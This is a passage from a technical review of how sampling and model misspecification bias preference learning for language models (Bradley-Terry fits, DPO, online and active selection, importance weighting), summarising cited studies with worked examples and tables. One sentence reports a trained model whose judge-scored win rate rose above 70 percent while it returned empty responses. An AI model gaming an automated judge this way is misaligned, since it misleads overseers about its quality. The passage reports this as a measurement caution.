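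Engineers trained the reference model on human writing and on good example answers, so it may already tend to produce responses that people like, for reasons that appear nowhere in the comparisons. If it almost never writes a certain type of answer, that absence is some evidence against the answer, like a blank area on the lead map, but the ordinary reward fit does not use this evidence.

This does not necessarily make the sampling preferential. The reference model is a stored program, so engineers can compute the probability it gives to any response and treat that probability as a recorded covariate, like distance from the smelter. An outside analyst who has only the text and the labels cannot do this.

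The harm would also differ from the harm to the lead map, where the main error was an average that was too high. A Bradley-Terry model can't make this error, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. If the model is correct and people compare every response often enough, the labels determine all the gaps between scores, whatever information the reference model had. The risk is in responses that people seldom or never compared, where the reward model has to extrapolate from answers that were mostly good.

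### Three answers that no scores can fit

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is a joke, B is a good serious answer and C is a poor serious answer. Sixty percent of people prefer the joke to either serious answer, and the other 40 percent prefer either serious answer to the joke. In both groups, 90 percent choose B over C. The probabilities are therefore:

- P(A beats B) = 0.6
- P(B beats C) = 0.9
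- P(A beats C) = 0.6.

The preferences are transitive, since A beats both B and C, and B beats C. But no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces all three probabilities. In a Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. That gives 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, or a 93 percent chance that A beats C, but the actual chance is 60 percent.

Maximum likelihood has to compromise, and the compromise depends on which pairs people compared. The table assumes unlimited data.

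| Pairs compared | Fitted order | Fitted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C only | A, B, C | 60% |
| A–C and B–C only | B, A, C | 14% |
| A–B and A–C only | A, then B and C tied | 60% |
| All three equally often | B, A, C | 46% |

In the second row, the odds of B over A are 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6, so the fitted model gives B a 6/7 chance of beating A, although most people prefer A. If engineers compare A–C and B–C equally often, the model ranks A first only when they compare A–B more than 1.5 times as often as each of the other two pairs.

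The error comes from a misspecified model, as with the straight line through the lead readings. It doesn't require preferential sampling, since the result would be the same if engineers had fixed the list of pairs before anyone saw an answer.

Real preferences may well have this structure, because the people who judge answers disagree. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with that user's own scores. Pooling different users' choices can produce data that no single set of scores fits. The standard reward model then represents a "mythical" user who may resemble nobody.

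*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for this kind of misfit. The test adds the true log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A. If each log-odds is the difference between two responses' scores, the differences cancel and the sum is zero. In the joke example, the sum is 0.41 + 2.20 − 0.41 = 2.20. Wills and colleagues prove that the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly when this sum is zero for almost every set of three responses. They call the average of the squared sum the triangle-curl.

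They also show how the triangle-curl limits training. The best achievable loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor by at most one eighth of the squared error in approximating the best-fitting scores, plus 1/24 of the triangle-curl. A larger network can shrink the approximation error to almost nothing but leaves the triangle-curl unchanged. If no probability is too close to 0 or 1, the excess loss also has a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, so a larger network cannot remove all of it. For the joke example, with all three answers equally common, the upper bound is 0.045 and the actual excess is about 0.032. Wills and colleagues have not yet developed a way to estimate the triangle-curl from real data, which engineers would need before they could use it as a diagnostic.

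### When the policy writes the pairs

In practice the policy usually writes both responses, so it determines how often each pair is compared. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) derive the best Bradley-Terry reward when both responses are independent draws from a policy π. With unlimited data, the fitted model gives every response the correct average chance of beating another draw from π. It can still be wrong about every individual pair, as long as each response's errors average to zero over draws from π.

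A higher score always means a higher average win rate, so the fitted order is the order of average win rates. In the joke example, the average win rate of the joke (A) exceeds that of the good serious answer (B) by 0.1 − 0.4c, where c is the share of the policy's responses that are the poor answer (C). The joke therefore comes first if c is below 25 percent, and the good serious answer comes first if c is above 25 percent.

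Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted reward's dependence on the policy generating the compared pairs is unavoidable. If the best Bradley-Terry fit under one policy gets even one pair wrong, some other policy that can write exactly the same responses has a best fit with different score gaps between them.

The proof starts from a response y whose chance of beating y′ is wrong in the fitted model. It then shifts the policy toward y′, halving the probability of every other response. The old fit matched y's average win rate under the old policy, but the new average gives more weight to the comparison with y′, which the fit gets wrong. The old fit therefore no longer matches y's average, so the new best fit must be different.

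A training loop changes its own policy in this way. Suppose the reference model generates A, B and C equally often. The first fit scores A at about 1.03, B at 1.17 and C at 0, so B ranks first. With β at 1, the updated policy generates A 40 percent of the time, B 46 percent and C 14 percent. C's share is now below 25 percent, so a fit to the second round ranks A first, as does a fit to equal numbers of comparisons from both rounds. The users' preferences never changed, and each round of responses depended only on a stored model and recorded labels.

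Near-duplicates can have the same effect. If the model words the poor answer in several slightly different ways, their combined share may pass 25 percent and move B to the top. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard fit is sensitive to near-duplicates in general and proposes giving less weight to responses that resemble many others.

Gölz and colleagues construct a case with severe consequences. People compare answers a and b with a popular answer c far more often than with each other. Most users get a little value from a and none from b, while a tiny minority gets a lot from b. They choose the values so that b does slightly better against c than a does. The fitted reward mostly reflects the comparisons with c, so it scores b above a.

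This matters because the reference model almost never writes c and the penalty keeps the trained policy close to the reference model, so the choice is between a and b. Training picks b, and users benefit far less on average than they would have from a. The ratio of the average benefit from a to that from b grows exponentially with how sharply users' choices respond to differences in value. If the two responses in a pair are not independent draws, the ratio has no upper limit.

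The construction requires the compared responses to come from a very different mix than the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the result can be when the two mixes are the same, as they nearly are when engineers use the reference model to write the responses for comparison. They are more concerned about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, because it is designed to show new and highly ranked models more often.

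### DPO as a weighted projection

In the joke example the fault lay with the assumption that each answer has one score. Direct preference optimization can fail even when that assumption is true, because the language model may be unable to express the right scores. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that with unlimited data DPO chooses, from all the rewards that the language model can express, the one that minimises

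the sum over pairs of n × KL(true choice probability, fitted choice probability).

Here n is the number of times people compared the pair, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The result is a projection, the closest available point to the truth, with distance weighted by the pair counts. If the language model can express the true reward, the distance is zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise, changing the counts changes which point is closest.

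The example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and writes the responses in the proportions e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally common and the average reward is 1. Making the first response more common than the third also makes the second less common than the third. The reward implied by the policy therefore always has the form (t, −t, 0), where t is β × θ, so it cannot match the true reward of (1, 2, 0).

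Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. People prefer the first, whose true reward is higher by 1, so DPO sets t to about 1. With β at 10, θ becomes 0.1. The first response rises from 33.3 to 36.7 percent, and the second, which is the best of the three, falls to 30.1 percent. The average reward drops to 0.97, so training has made the model worse.

If nearly all the comparisons are instead between the first response and the second, DPO sets t to −0.5. The best response rises to 35.0 percent and the average reward to 1.02. The two-stage method would reach nearly the same result if it had learned the true rewards.

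Every response in this example started with a one-in-three chance, so the failure occurred even though overlap held throughout. More data or a better optimiser would not have prevented it either. A real language model has billions of adjustable numbers instead of one, but still far fewer than there are possible prompts and responses. The example proves that a reversal can happen, but we can infer little from it about how often reversals occur.

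### What a set of comparisons can recover

Pukdee and colleagues prove a result of the same form for reward models, with the pair frequencies again as weights. They also tested it on artificial data by altering a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no scores could fit them exactly, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training came close to those scores in both versions, but the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. More data cannot remove all of this difference.

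In their analysis, the Bradley-Terry model is certain to fit if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are independent, as when one process produces all the winners and another all the losers. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency among winners and its frequency among losers. Independence fails badly when someone creates the winner by editing the loser, so such data deserve some suspicion.

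Engineers could satisfy the condition by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. But the scores would then measure the difference between the two generators. They would match human preferences only if the generators differed in exactly the ways people care about.

Even a correct model can learn poorly from badly chosen pairs. Pukdee and colleagues trace this to two quantities, margin and connectivity. The margin is the gap between two responses' true scores. When it is wide, the estimated scores can be somewhat wrong and still put the responses in the right order. Connectivity, a graded version of overlap, measures how well the compared pairs distinguish between candidate reward functions. It is low if two functions could nearly agree on all the training pairs and still disagree widely on the responses that matter later.

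To see whether this matters in practice, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

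SHP did better than the two safety-related data sets despite its smaller margins, and its high connectivity may be the reason. But HH-RLHF had nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly larger margins, and its accuracy was no better. The comparison also covers only four data sets, and the test labels came from another reward model instead of from people.

### Remedies and their limits

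Munos and colleagues propose replacing single scores with a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people would choose. Given enough data, the model predicts the true probability of each choice for every pair, whichever policy wrote the responses. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theory calls a Nash equilibrium.

In the joke example, without a penalty, this policy always writes A, no matter how often the original policy wrote C. But the method needs some comparisons of A with B. If people compared only A–C and B–C, a two-response model would have to extrapolate the missing probability, just as the reward model did. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data or an imperfect network, the learned preferences may still depend on where the data came from. In their experiment on summarising text, several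 versions of the method did well against a standard method, but a large language model judged the summaries. They also say the comparison was not meant to show which approach is superior.

The joke may not be the right answer, since 40 percent of people would rather have either of the others. Gölz and colleagues prove that the Nash method achieves at least a certain fraction of the best possible average benefit, regardless of how engineers sample the pairs. The fraction depends on how sharply users' choices respond to value. It is about 39 percent if users pick the better answer 99.3 percent of the time when that answer gives them the maximum value and the other gives them none. No method can guarantee more when each user supplies a single comparison and there are many possible answers, because different populations can produce identical data.

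A less radical change keeps the scores but drops the assumption that the Bradley-Terry formula converts a gap in scores into a probability. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates the relationship between gap and probability from the data. This helps if, for instance, people choose more erratically than the usual formula allows. It still cannot fit the joke example as long as a wider gap means a higher chance of winning. A's lead over C would be its lead over B plus B's lead over C, so A would have to beat C more than 90 percent of the time.

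Gopalan and colleagues modify DPO by adding an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response in the training data. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes that, to a first approximation, would not alter which policy is best. The numbers can then account for the part of the true reward that the language model cannot express. With this change, the result in the example with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 no longer depends on the pair counts.

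They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4 percent before training, 27.1 percent after ordinary DPO and 39.3 percent with the added numbers. The improvement is large, but the benchmark scores do not show that removing the effect of the pair counts caused it. The proof applies only when the penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. It also assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the method does not address the kind of misfit that Wills and colleagues measure.

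Other researchers try to prevent the mix of responses from drifting. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, studied a loop in which the model writes two responses to each new prompt and the winner is chosen using its own implied reward. These labels contain no new evidence of what people prefer, so nothing corrects the loop. Over several rounds, the features the model favoured, such as a particular style or tone, moved steadily away from those favoured in the initial comparisons.

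Their remedy uses GPT-4o to infer which features mattered in 10,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback that an AI model had labeled. It then assigns features to new prompts in the same overall proportions and instructs the model to write responses that match. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of instruction following, the win rate rose by 7.66 points over the starting model, 2.11 points more than with a loop that used a separate reward model as judge. Because the proportions stay fixed, if the mix of features behind the AI labels differs from what the eventual users want, every later round will preserve the difference.

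## Experiments on letting a model choose its comparisons

Engineers who let a model write its own comparisons have to decide whether those comparisons should represent the responses of the starting model, the model at its current stage of training, or the finished model. A reward model that is accurate for one model's responses can be inaccurate for another's.

Suppose the starting model gives plain answers 80 percent of the time and detailed answers 20 percent, and training reverses those shares. People compare plain answers only with plain ones and detailed answers only with detailed ones, and the share of each kind of pair matches the model's mix of answers. One reward model picks the preferred answer in 90 percent of plain pairs and 60 percent of detailed pairs. A second does so in 65 percent of plain pairs and 80 percent of detailed pairs. The first is more accurate on the starting model's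 mix, at 84 percent to the second's 68, but the second is more accurate on the finished model's mix, at 77 percent to the first's 66.

### Whether the data should follow the model

The finished model's responses are a natural target for the reward model because users will read them. Mistakes about answers the finished model never writes don't affect users. Engineers can't sample from the finished model before they train it, but the current model's responses are usually closer to the finished model's than the starting model's are. As the policy improves, the reward model also has to learn to tell good answers from slightly better ones, and a weak starting model rarely writes two good answers to compare. On this view, engineers should want the data to drift, and weighting the comparisons back to the starting model's proportions would make the reward model worse where it is used.

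The objection is that the reward model helps determine what the finished model writes. An answer may be missing because people dislike it or because an early reward model scored it too low. Suppose an answer makes up 10 percent of the starting model's responses and is as good as the rest, but its fitted score is 1 point too low. With a penalty strength β of 0.2, updating the policy divides the odds of that answer by e⁵, or about 148. In 10,000 comparisons of two responses each, the answer would appear about 15 times instead of 2,000.

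If the score were too high instead, the policy would write the answer more often and people would soon correct the mistake. Drift therefore tends to correct overestimates and preserve underestimates. It also leaves gaps that matter if engineers later weaken the penalty or reuse the labels to train a different model.

### Greedy sampling

How serious this loss of coverage is depends partly on the Kullback–Leibler penalty usually included in the objective. In greedy sampling, the learner fits a reward to the comparisons so far and adopts the best policy for that fit, without a bonus for uncertain responses. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that this can work well when the objective includes the penalty.

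Wu and colleagues' algorithm follows the usual online loop, except that in each round the current policy writes only one response and the reference model writes the other. They show that the regret, which is the total amount by which reward minus penalty falls short of the ideal policy's, grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Between 10,000 and a million rounds, the logarithm grows by half, while the square root in the earlier guarantee for general preferences grows tenfold.

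The proof works because the penalty keeps the policy random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any fitted reward multiplies each reference probability by a factor between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). Every response the reference model can write therefore still has some chance of appearing, so overlap never fails completely.

With β at 1, as in their simulation, no response becomes more than 2.7 times rarer. But *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) notes that engineers usually choose a small β, and cites values of about 0.01 and 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. At 0.02, the limit is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The regret bound contains the same factor, so at that setting it guarantees nothing over any feasible number of rounds.

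The theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the fitted class can represent the true preferences. This is the most important assumption here, because it rules out the misspecified models whose best fit depends on which pairs people compare. Wu and colleagues prove one version for Bradley-Terry rewards and another for two-response preference models. A two-response model can represent the joke example, but the theorem still requires the true preferences to lie in whichever class the engineers fit.

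For a fixed data set, the guarantee uses the starting model as the target population. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is the largest ratio, across all pairs, of how often the starting model would produce a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If the starting model produces some pair 10 percent of the time and that pair makes up 1 percent of the data, the coefficient is at least 10.

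Kang analyses a version in which the current policy writes both responses, and counts only the reward lost by choosing the response with the highest fitted score. The expected total loss stays below a fixed limit however long training runs. Besides realizability, the proof requires every reward in the fitted class to score its best response above the second best by at least a fixed margin. In simulations with six possible responses and 200 rounds, the loss per round fell almost to zero before round 100. But Kang had searched for a problem with a clear gap between the best two responses, and the fitted class included a reward that ties all six, which violates the margin requirement. Kang therefore presents the simulation as an illustration, not as a check of every assumption.

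### How exploration can fail

Li and Yan show that exploration bonuses, which are meant to keep a learner from neglecting good answers, can instead cause it to neglect them. In their first example, the starting model writes three answers equally often. Answer A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have true rewards of 0. The algorithm favours reward estimates that imply a large improvement over a fixed comparison policy, provided they fit the data reasonably well.

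Suppose the comparison policy mostly writes A. If A does not come up in the first round, the algorithm's estimates of how B and C compare with A remain uncertain, and its bonus makes the policy write B and C. People then compare B with C, which gives no information about A. The policy has at least a 16 percent chance of staying at least half a point below the best achievable value for up to exp(r/β)/2 rounds, where r is the largest reward the algorithm allows. If r/β is 20, that is about 240 million rounds.

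Li and Yan's second example shows that comparing each new response with one from the reference model, as Wu and colleagues do, does not always fix the problem. In this example, the reference model nearly always writes a terrible answer with a reward of 0, while two much better answers have rewards of 10 and 8. These beat the terrible answer 99.995 and 99.97 percent of the time, so even thousands of comparisons with it hardly show which of the two is better. Li and Yan prove a smaller harm here, a shortfall of at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1/64.

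Both examples concern algorithms with a bonus, so they do not contradict the result for greedy sampling. That result includes a factor of exp(1/β), which allows similarly long delays. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measuring the predicted improvement relative to the current policy. For small β, their regret bound grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, without the exponential factor. The analysis covers a single prompt with a separate reward for each answer and assumes choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so misspecification cannot arise.

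### The model's own responses compared with outside data

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with two rounds of DPO. In each round, the model learned either from outside responses in UltraFeedback or from responses it had just written (on-policy data). The same preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length.

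| Data in rounds 1 and 2 | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Outside, then outside | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Outside, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then outside | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3, the strongest model at the start, did best throughout when trained on its own responses. Zephyr needed a round of outside data first, and Phi-2 changed little whatever data it was trained on. Two other weak models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, did better with outside data than with their own from every starting point. Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak model needs diverse responses first and good ones later.

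They tested this explanation by training Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3, which were higher in quality than the outside data but less diverse. In the first round, Zephyr's score rose by 5.4 points with Llama-3's responses, 12.7 with outside data and 5.6 with its own responses. In a second round, after a first round on outside data, the gains were 8.6 points with Llama-3's responses, 3.0 with more outside data and 12.5 with Zephyr's own responses. Llama-3's responses produced about two thirds of the second-round gain from Zephyr's own, so much of the apparent benefit of on-policy data may come from its quality.

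Sun and colleagues also suggest using the preference model to compare the model's own responses with the outside ones, and training on whichever set wins more often. This rule failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own data. Zephyr's own responses won more often, but training on outside data gave the larger gain.

These results support drift for strong models, at least as measured by their final answers. The trial does not measure the loss of coverage, because AlpacaEval does not test how well a model's implied reward ranks answers the model has stopped writing.

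### Active selection against random selection

When the current policy writes the responses, engineers can still choose which ones to compare. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested its active rule, based on uncertainty and score gaps, against random selection from the same policy's responses. The experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters and data sets of 10,000 examples. Both rules had the same labelling budget, and other models supplied the labels.

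With GPT-5 as labeller and judge, Qwen2.5 7B beat its starting version 54.7 percent of the time after training on randomly selected comparisons and 49.0 percent after training on actively selected ones. With the smaller GPT-5-mini in both roles, it won 58.1 and 51.6 percent of the time, respectively. Active selection did better than random selection in some other settings, but not consistently, and each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random selection.

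Active selection showed its clearest benefit in harmlessness training for Gemma 2B. With one reward model as labeller, random selection lowered average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 12.4 points, while active selection lowered it by only 0.4. Some of the random runs had collapsed. But with the same labeller and UltraFeedback prompts, Llama-3.2 3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. With three runs per setting, a single collapsed run can produce such a difference.

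The win rates also need caution because the labeller acted as the judge. In one case, Gemma 2B's win rate rose above 70 percent even though the model ended up returning an empty response to all 16 sampled prompts. The random baseline also changes during training because its pairs are drawn from the current policy's responses. A tie with it therefore does not show that either sample represents a fixed population.

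### Different winners for DPO and reward models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used responses from a fixed set of 30 models. For each prompt, a selection rule chose two of the 30 responses, and a language model judged them. Most of the active rules measured uncertainty by how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed.

The experimenters then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting data set, once with DPO and once as a reward model. The DPO column in the table gives the average gain on four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general quality. The last column gives the gain on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the DPO column and below 0.02 in the last column as noise.

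| Rule | Pair selected | DPO gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely winners | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its most threatening rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | A likely winner and a likely loser | 0.127 | 0.312 |
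| DeltaUCB | The widest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | Always the same large and small Qwen 3 models | 0.137 | 0.100 |

InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from earlier work on bandits with paired comparisons. All three did worse than random selection for DPO, and double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB also did worse for reward models. Those two methods are designed to find the best response, so they often compare two strong responses that differ little. The two new rules pair a strong response with a much weaker one, which gives a clearer training signal. With DPO, training on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs gave better results than training on 60,000 randomly selected pairs.

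DeltaQwen requests no labels and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It gave the best DPO result but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety. It also fits the warning by Pukdee and colleagues about using one generator for good answers and another for bad ones. DeltaQwen's advantage disappeared when the experimenters replaced DPO with two related training methods. Random selection did well with those methods if the data set was large.

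The best rule therefore depends on what engineers will train and how they will train it. The 30 response writers never changed, so the trial does not test what happens when the policy's own responses drift.

Engineers can also select prompts. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to estimate the chance that one response beats another, for many pairs of responses to the same prompt, and calculates the variance of these chances. If all the responses are equally good, every chance is 50 percent and the variance is zero. The paper proves an upper limit on the size of a prompt's DPO update. The limit is a constant times the cube root of a similar variance, calculated from the model's own implied reward, so a prompt with one eighth of that variance has half the limit.

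In the experiments, high-variance prompts gave better results than random ones, and the top 10 percent of UltraFeedback prompts by variance gave better results than the whole data set. But selecting for high variance drops prompts such as "Are you an AI assistant?", whose answers barely differ, so the remaining prompts no longer reflect how often users ask each kind of question.

### Requesting labels where reward models disagree

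In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) choose which prompts need an outside label. The current policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the one it scores highest. The entropy of the votes measures their disagreement and is zero when the vote is unanimous. An outside labeller compares responses to the prompts whose entropy is above a threshold, which is recalculated for each batch, and the ensemble labels pairs for the rest.

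The policy trains on both the outside labels and the ensemble's labels. The reward models in the ensemble train only on the outside labels because, according to Singhal and colleagues, the ensemble's own labels would gradually corrupt its estimates. The table compares the method's final length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores with those of ordinary online DPO and SEA, an earlier method that also uses an ensemble. The number of outside labels is in brackets.

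| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.9 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
| Llama-3 8B | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |

AERO matched or slightly beat SEA with 30 to 40 percent fewer labels, although the 8-billion-parameter result comes from a single run. As a control, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the labeller on the smallest Llama model but picked them at random. Over three runs, AERO had a higher average win rate than random selection at every labelling budget they shared, so the choice of prompts helped beyond the saving from using fewer labels.

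The labeller was a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same comparison. People are less consistent, which matters because AERO discards a pair as too close when its ensemble predicts a chance of roughly 29 to 71 percent that one response is preferred to the other. If the ensemble correctly predicted that 60 percent of people prefer the joke to the good serious answer, AERO would discard that comparison.

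The reward models can also agree and still be wrong, because they all learn from the same outside labels and can share a mistake. Like the road classifier, the method would then request no label where it needed one, and it would train the policy on the ensemble's mistaken label. Keeping the ensemble's own labels out of its training prevents it from reinforcing the mistake but does not correct it.

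### Tests against a fixed target population

None of these language-model trials directly measures bias relative to a fixed target population. Measuring it would require drawing a set of prompts and responses from, say, the starting model, and checking after each round whether the fitted preferences for that set had moved away from the labeller's. Programs supplied the labels in most of the trials, so the experimenters could have labelled such a set with little effort.

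RewardBench 2 comes closest to a shared test on a random sample from the starting, current or finished model. The ActiveUltraFeedback trial used it to test every reward model, but it is a general benchmark, not such a sample. AlpacaEval win rates use fixed prompts, but the responses change with the policy.

Kang's simulation uses known rewards and draws new test prompts from the original distribution, so it measures error against a fixed population of prompts. However, it scores only the top response. The fitted reward also has the same mathematical form as the true one, so the simulation cannot show bias from a misspecified model.

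In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) give the learner a fixed pool of response pairs. It must identify the preferred response in every pair, with high probability and as few labels as possible. If the plausible log-odds for a pair run from 1 to 4, the range is wide but the winner is already clear. If they run from −0.2 to 0.3, the range is narrow but the winner is unknown, so the learner should use its labels on that pair. Common design rules depend only on the width of the range and would favour the first pair.

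Since the learner has to get every pair right, it does not need to know how often each one occurs in use. But the guarantee again assumes realizability, here that the log-odds are a linear function of recorded features, and it also assumes there are no exact ties. If the linear model is wrong, there may be no setting that gets every pair right, and concentrating labels on near-ties could worsen the fit for pairs with a clear winner.

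## Which corrections carry over to preference data

Engineers have one advantage over map-makers, because programs often choose which answers people compare and can record how they chose. The table lists the main corrections from surveys, maps and ecology, and what each requires.

| Correction | What it needs | What a preference pipeline can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded covariates | Every shared cause of the choice and the preference, with overlap at each value | The settings of its own programs, but rarely users' aims |
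| Selection weights | The probability of each choice | Exact probabilities for the model's responses, only estimates for users' behaviour |
| Joint model of choice and reward | A rule linking the two, and something like spatial smoothness | Assumptions only |
| Random share of comparisons | A fixed distribution to draw from | All of it, at the cost of some labels |
| Effort measures and post-stratification | The number of chances to rate, and the size of each user group | Much of it inside the company, little outside |

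The published tests on preference data mostly concern weights. For the other corrections, the case rests mainly on reasoning from surveys and maps.

### Recorded covariates

A pipeline can easily record which model version wrote each response, where the prompt came from and the sampling settings. It can also store the rules of every filter and the pairs that the filters rejected.

Sampling settings change the probability of each response. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Lowering the temperature setting shifts probability towards the more likely tokens. If the model gives two possible tokens chances of 80 and 20 percent, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to 88 and 12 percent. Another setting, top-p, can exclude the least likely tokens, so some responses never appear and overlap fails.

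Both responses in a pair share the same prompt source, so adding a constant for each source doesn't change the difference between their scores. A covariate like this can affect the comparison only by changing how much some feature of a response is worth. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* gives the example of conciseness, which people value more in a summary than in creative writing.

Model version is more useful for grouping comparisons than as an input to the reward. Grouping lets engineers see whether the reward model makes more mistakes on some versions' responses. As an input, version would make a response's score depend on which model wrote it, and the reward model would have no data on the next version.

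Recording a covariate does not help if overlap is missing. The same paper used data in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, each on their own kind of prompt. Earlier researchers had added artificial labels for the missing combinations, so the experimenters could vary how often the prompt type matched the labeller's aim. Every reward model received the aim as an input. When the two always matched in training, accuracy on mismatched cases was just under 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy rose with more mismatches in the training data. Training the model to discard information about the prompt type also helped, but could not make up for a complete lack of overlap.

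### Selection weights and their cost

Weighting restores the target population's proportions but makes estimates less precise. Suppose engineers have 90 comparisons of plain answers and 10 of detailed ones, and want both types to count equally. Each plain comparison gets a weight of 50/90, or 0.56, and each detailed one gets 50/10, or 5. The effective sample size is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

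which is 100² / (90 × 0.56² + 10 × 5²), or about 36. If both types of label are equally noisy, the weighted average is only as precise as a simple average of 36 comparisons. With 99 comparisons of one type and 1 of the other, the figure would be about 4.

Weights for whole responses are far worse. To make old comparisons represent a new policy, engineers weight each one by the new policy's probability of writing both responses, divided by the old policy's. This weight is the product of a ratio for every token, so small differences build up. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a typical ratio is within about 10 percent of the average. For two responses of 200 tokens each, the logarithm of the weight has a variance of 400 × 0.1², or 4. If it follows a bell curve, the effective share of the sample is e⁻⁴, so 10,000 comparisons are worth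 about 180. With responses twice as long, the same 10,000 comparisons are worth about 3.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied such weights to the reward model's loss, targeting the current policy's responses rather than a fixed population. They assume the reward model is misspecified and prove that, with enough data, the weighted fit does as well on those responses as the best reward model in its class. The proof assumes the weights have an upper limit, and the bound on the error is proportional to that limit.

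All the main language experiments used flattened weights to control the variance. The denominator of each weight was a mixture of 90 percent old policy and 10 percent new policy, which limits the weight to 10. The result was then raised to the power 0.001, so no weight could exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.0023. A pair that the new policy was 10⁴³ times less likely to write than the old policy would still have a weight of about 0.9. The weighting therefore probably left the proportions of the data almost unchanged.

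On a summarising task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the method nevertheless raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9 percent with standard training to 71.4 percent with two rounds and 73.6 percent with three. A large reward model provided both the preference labels and the final judgements. But the method also changes the penalty, so that each round keeps the policy close to the previous round's policy instead of the starting one. In a single-run comparison, standard training scored 59.6 percent, the new penalty alone 67.5 percent, and the full two-round method 68.6 percent, so most of the gain came from the penalty. The remaining 1.1 points could be chance, since standard training scored 64.4 percent in another run, almost 5 points higher.

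Stronger weights did not visibly improve results. Without the mixture, the win rate was 72.2 percent with a power of 0.03 and 74.3 percent with a power of 0.001.

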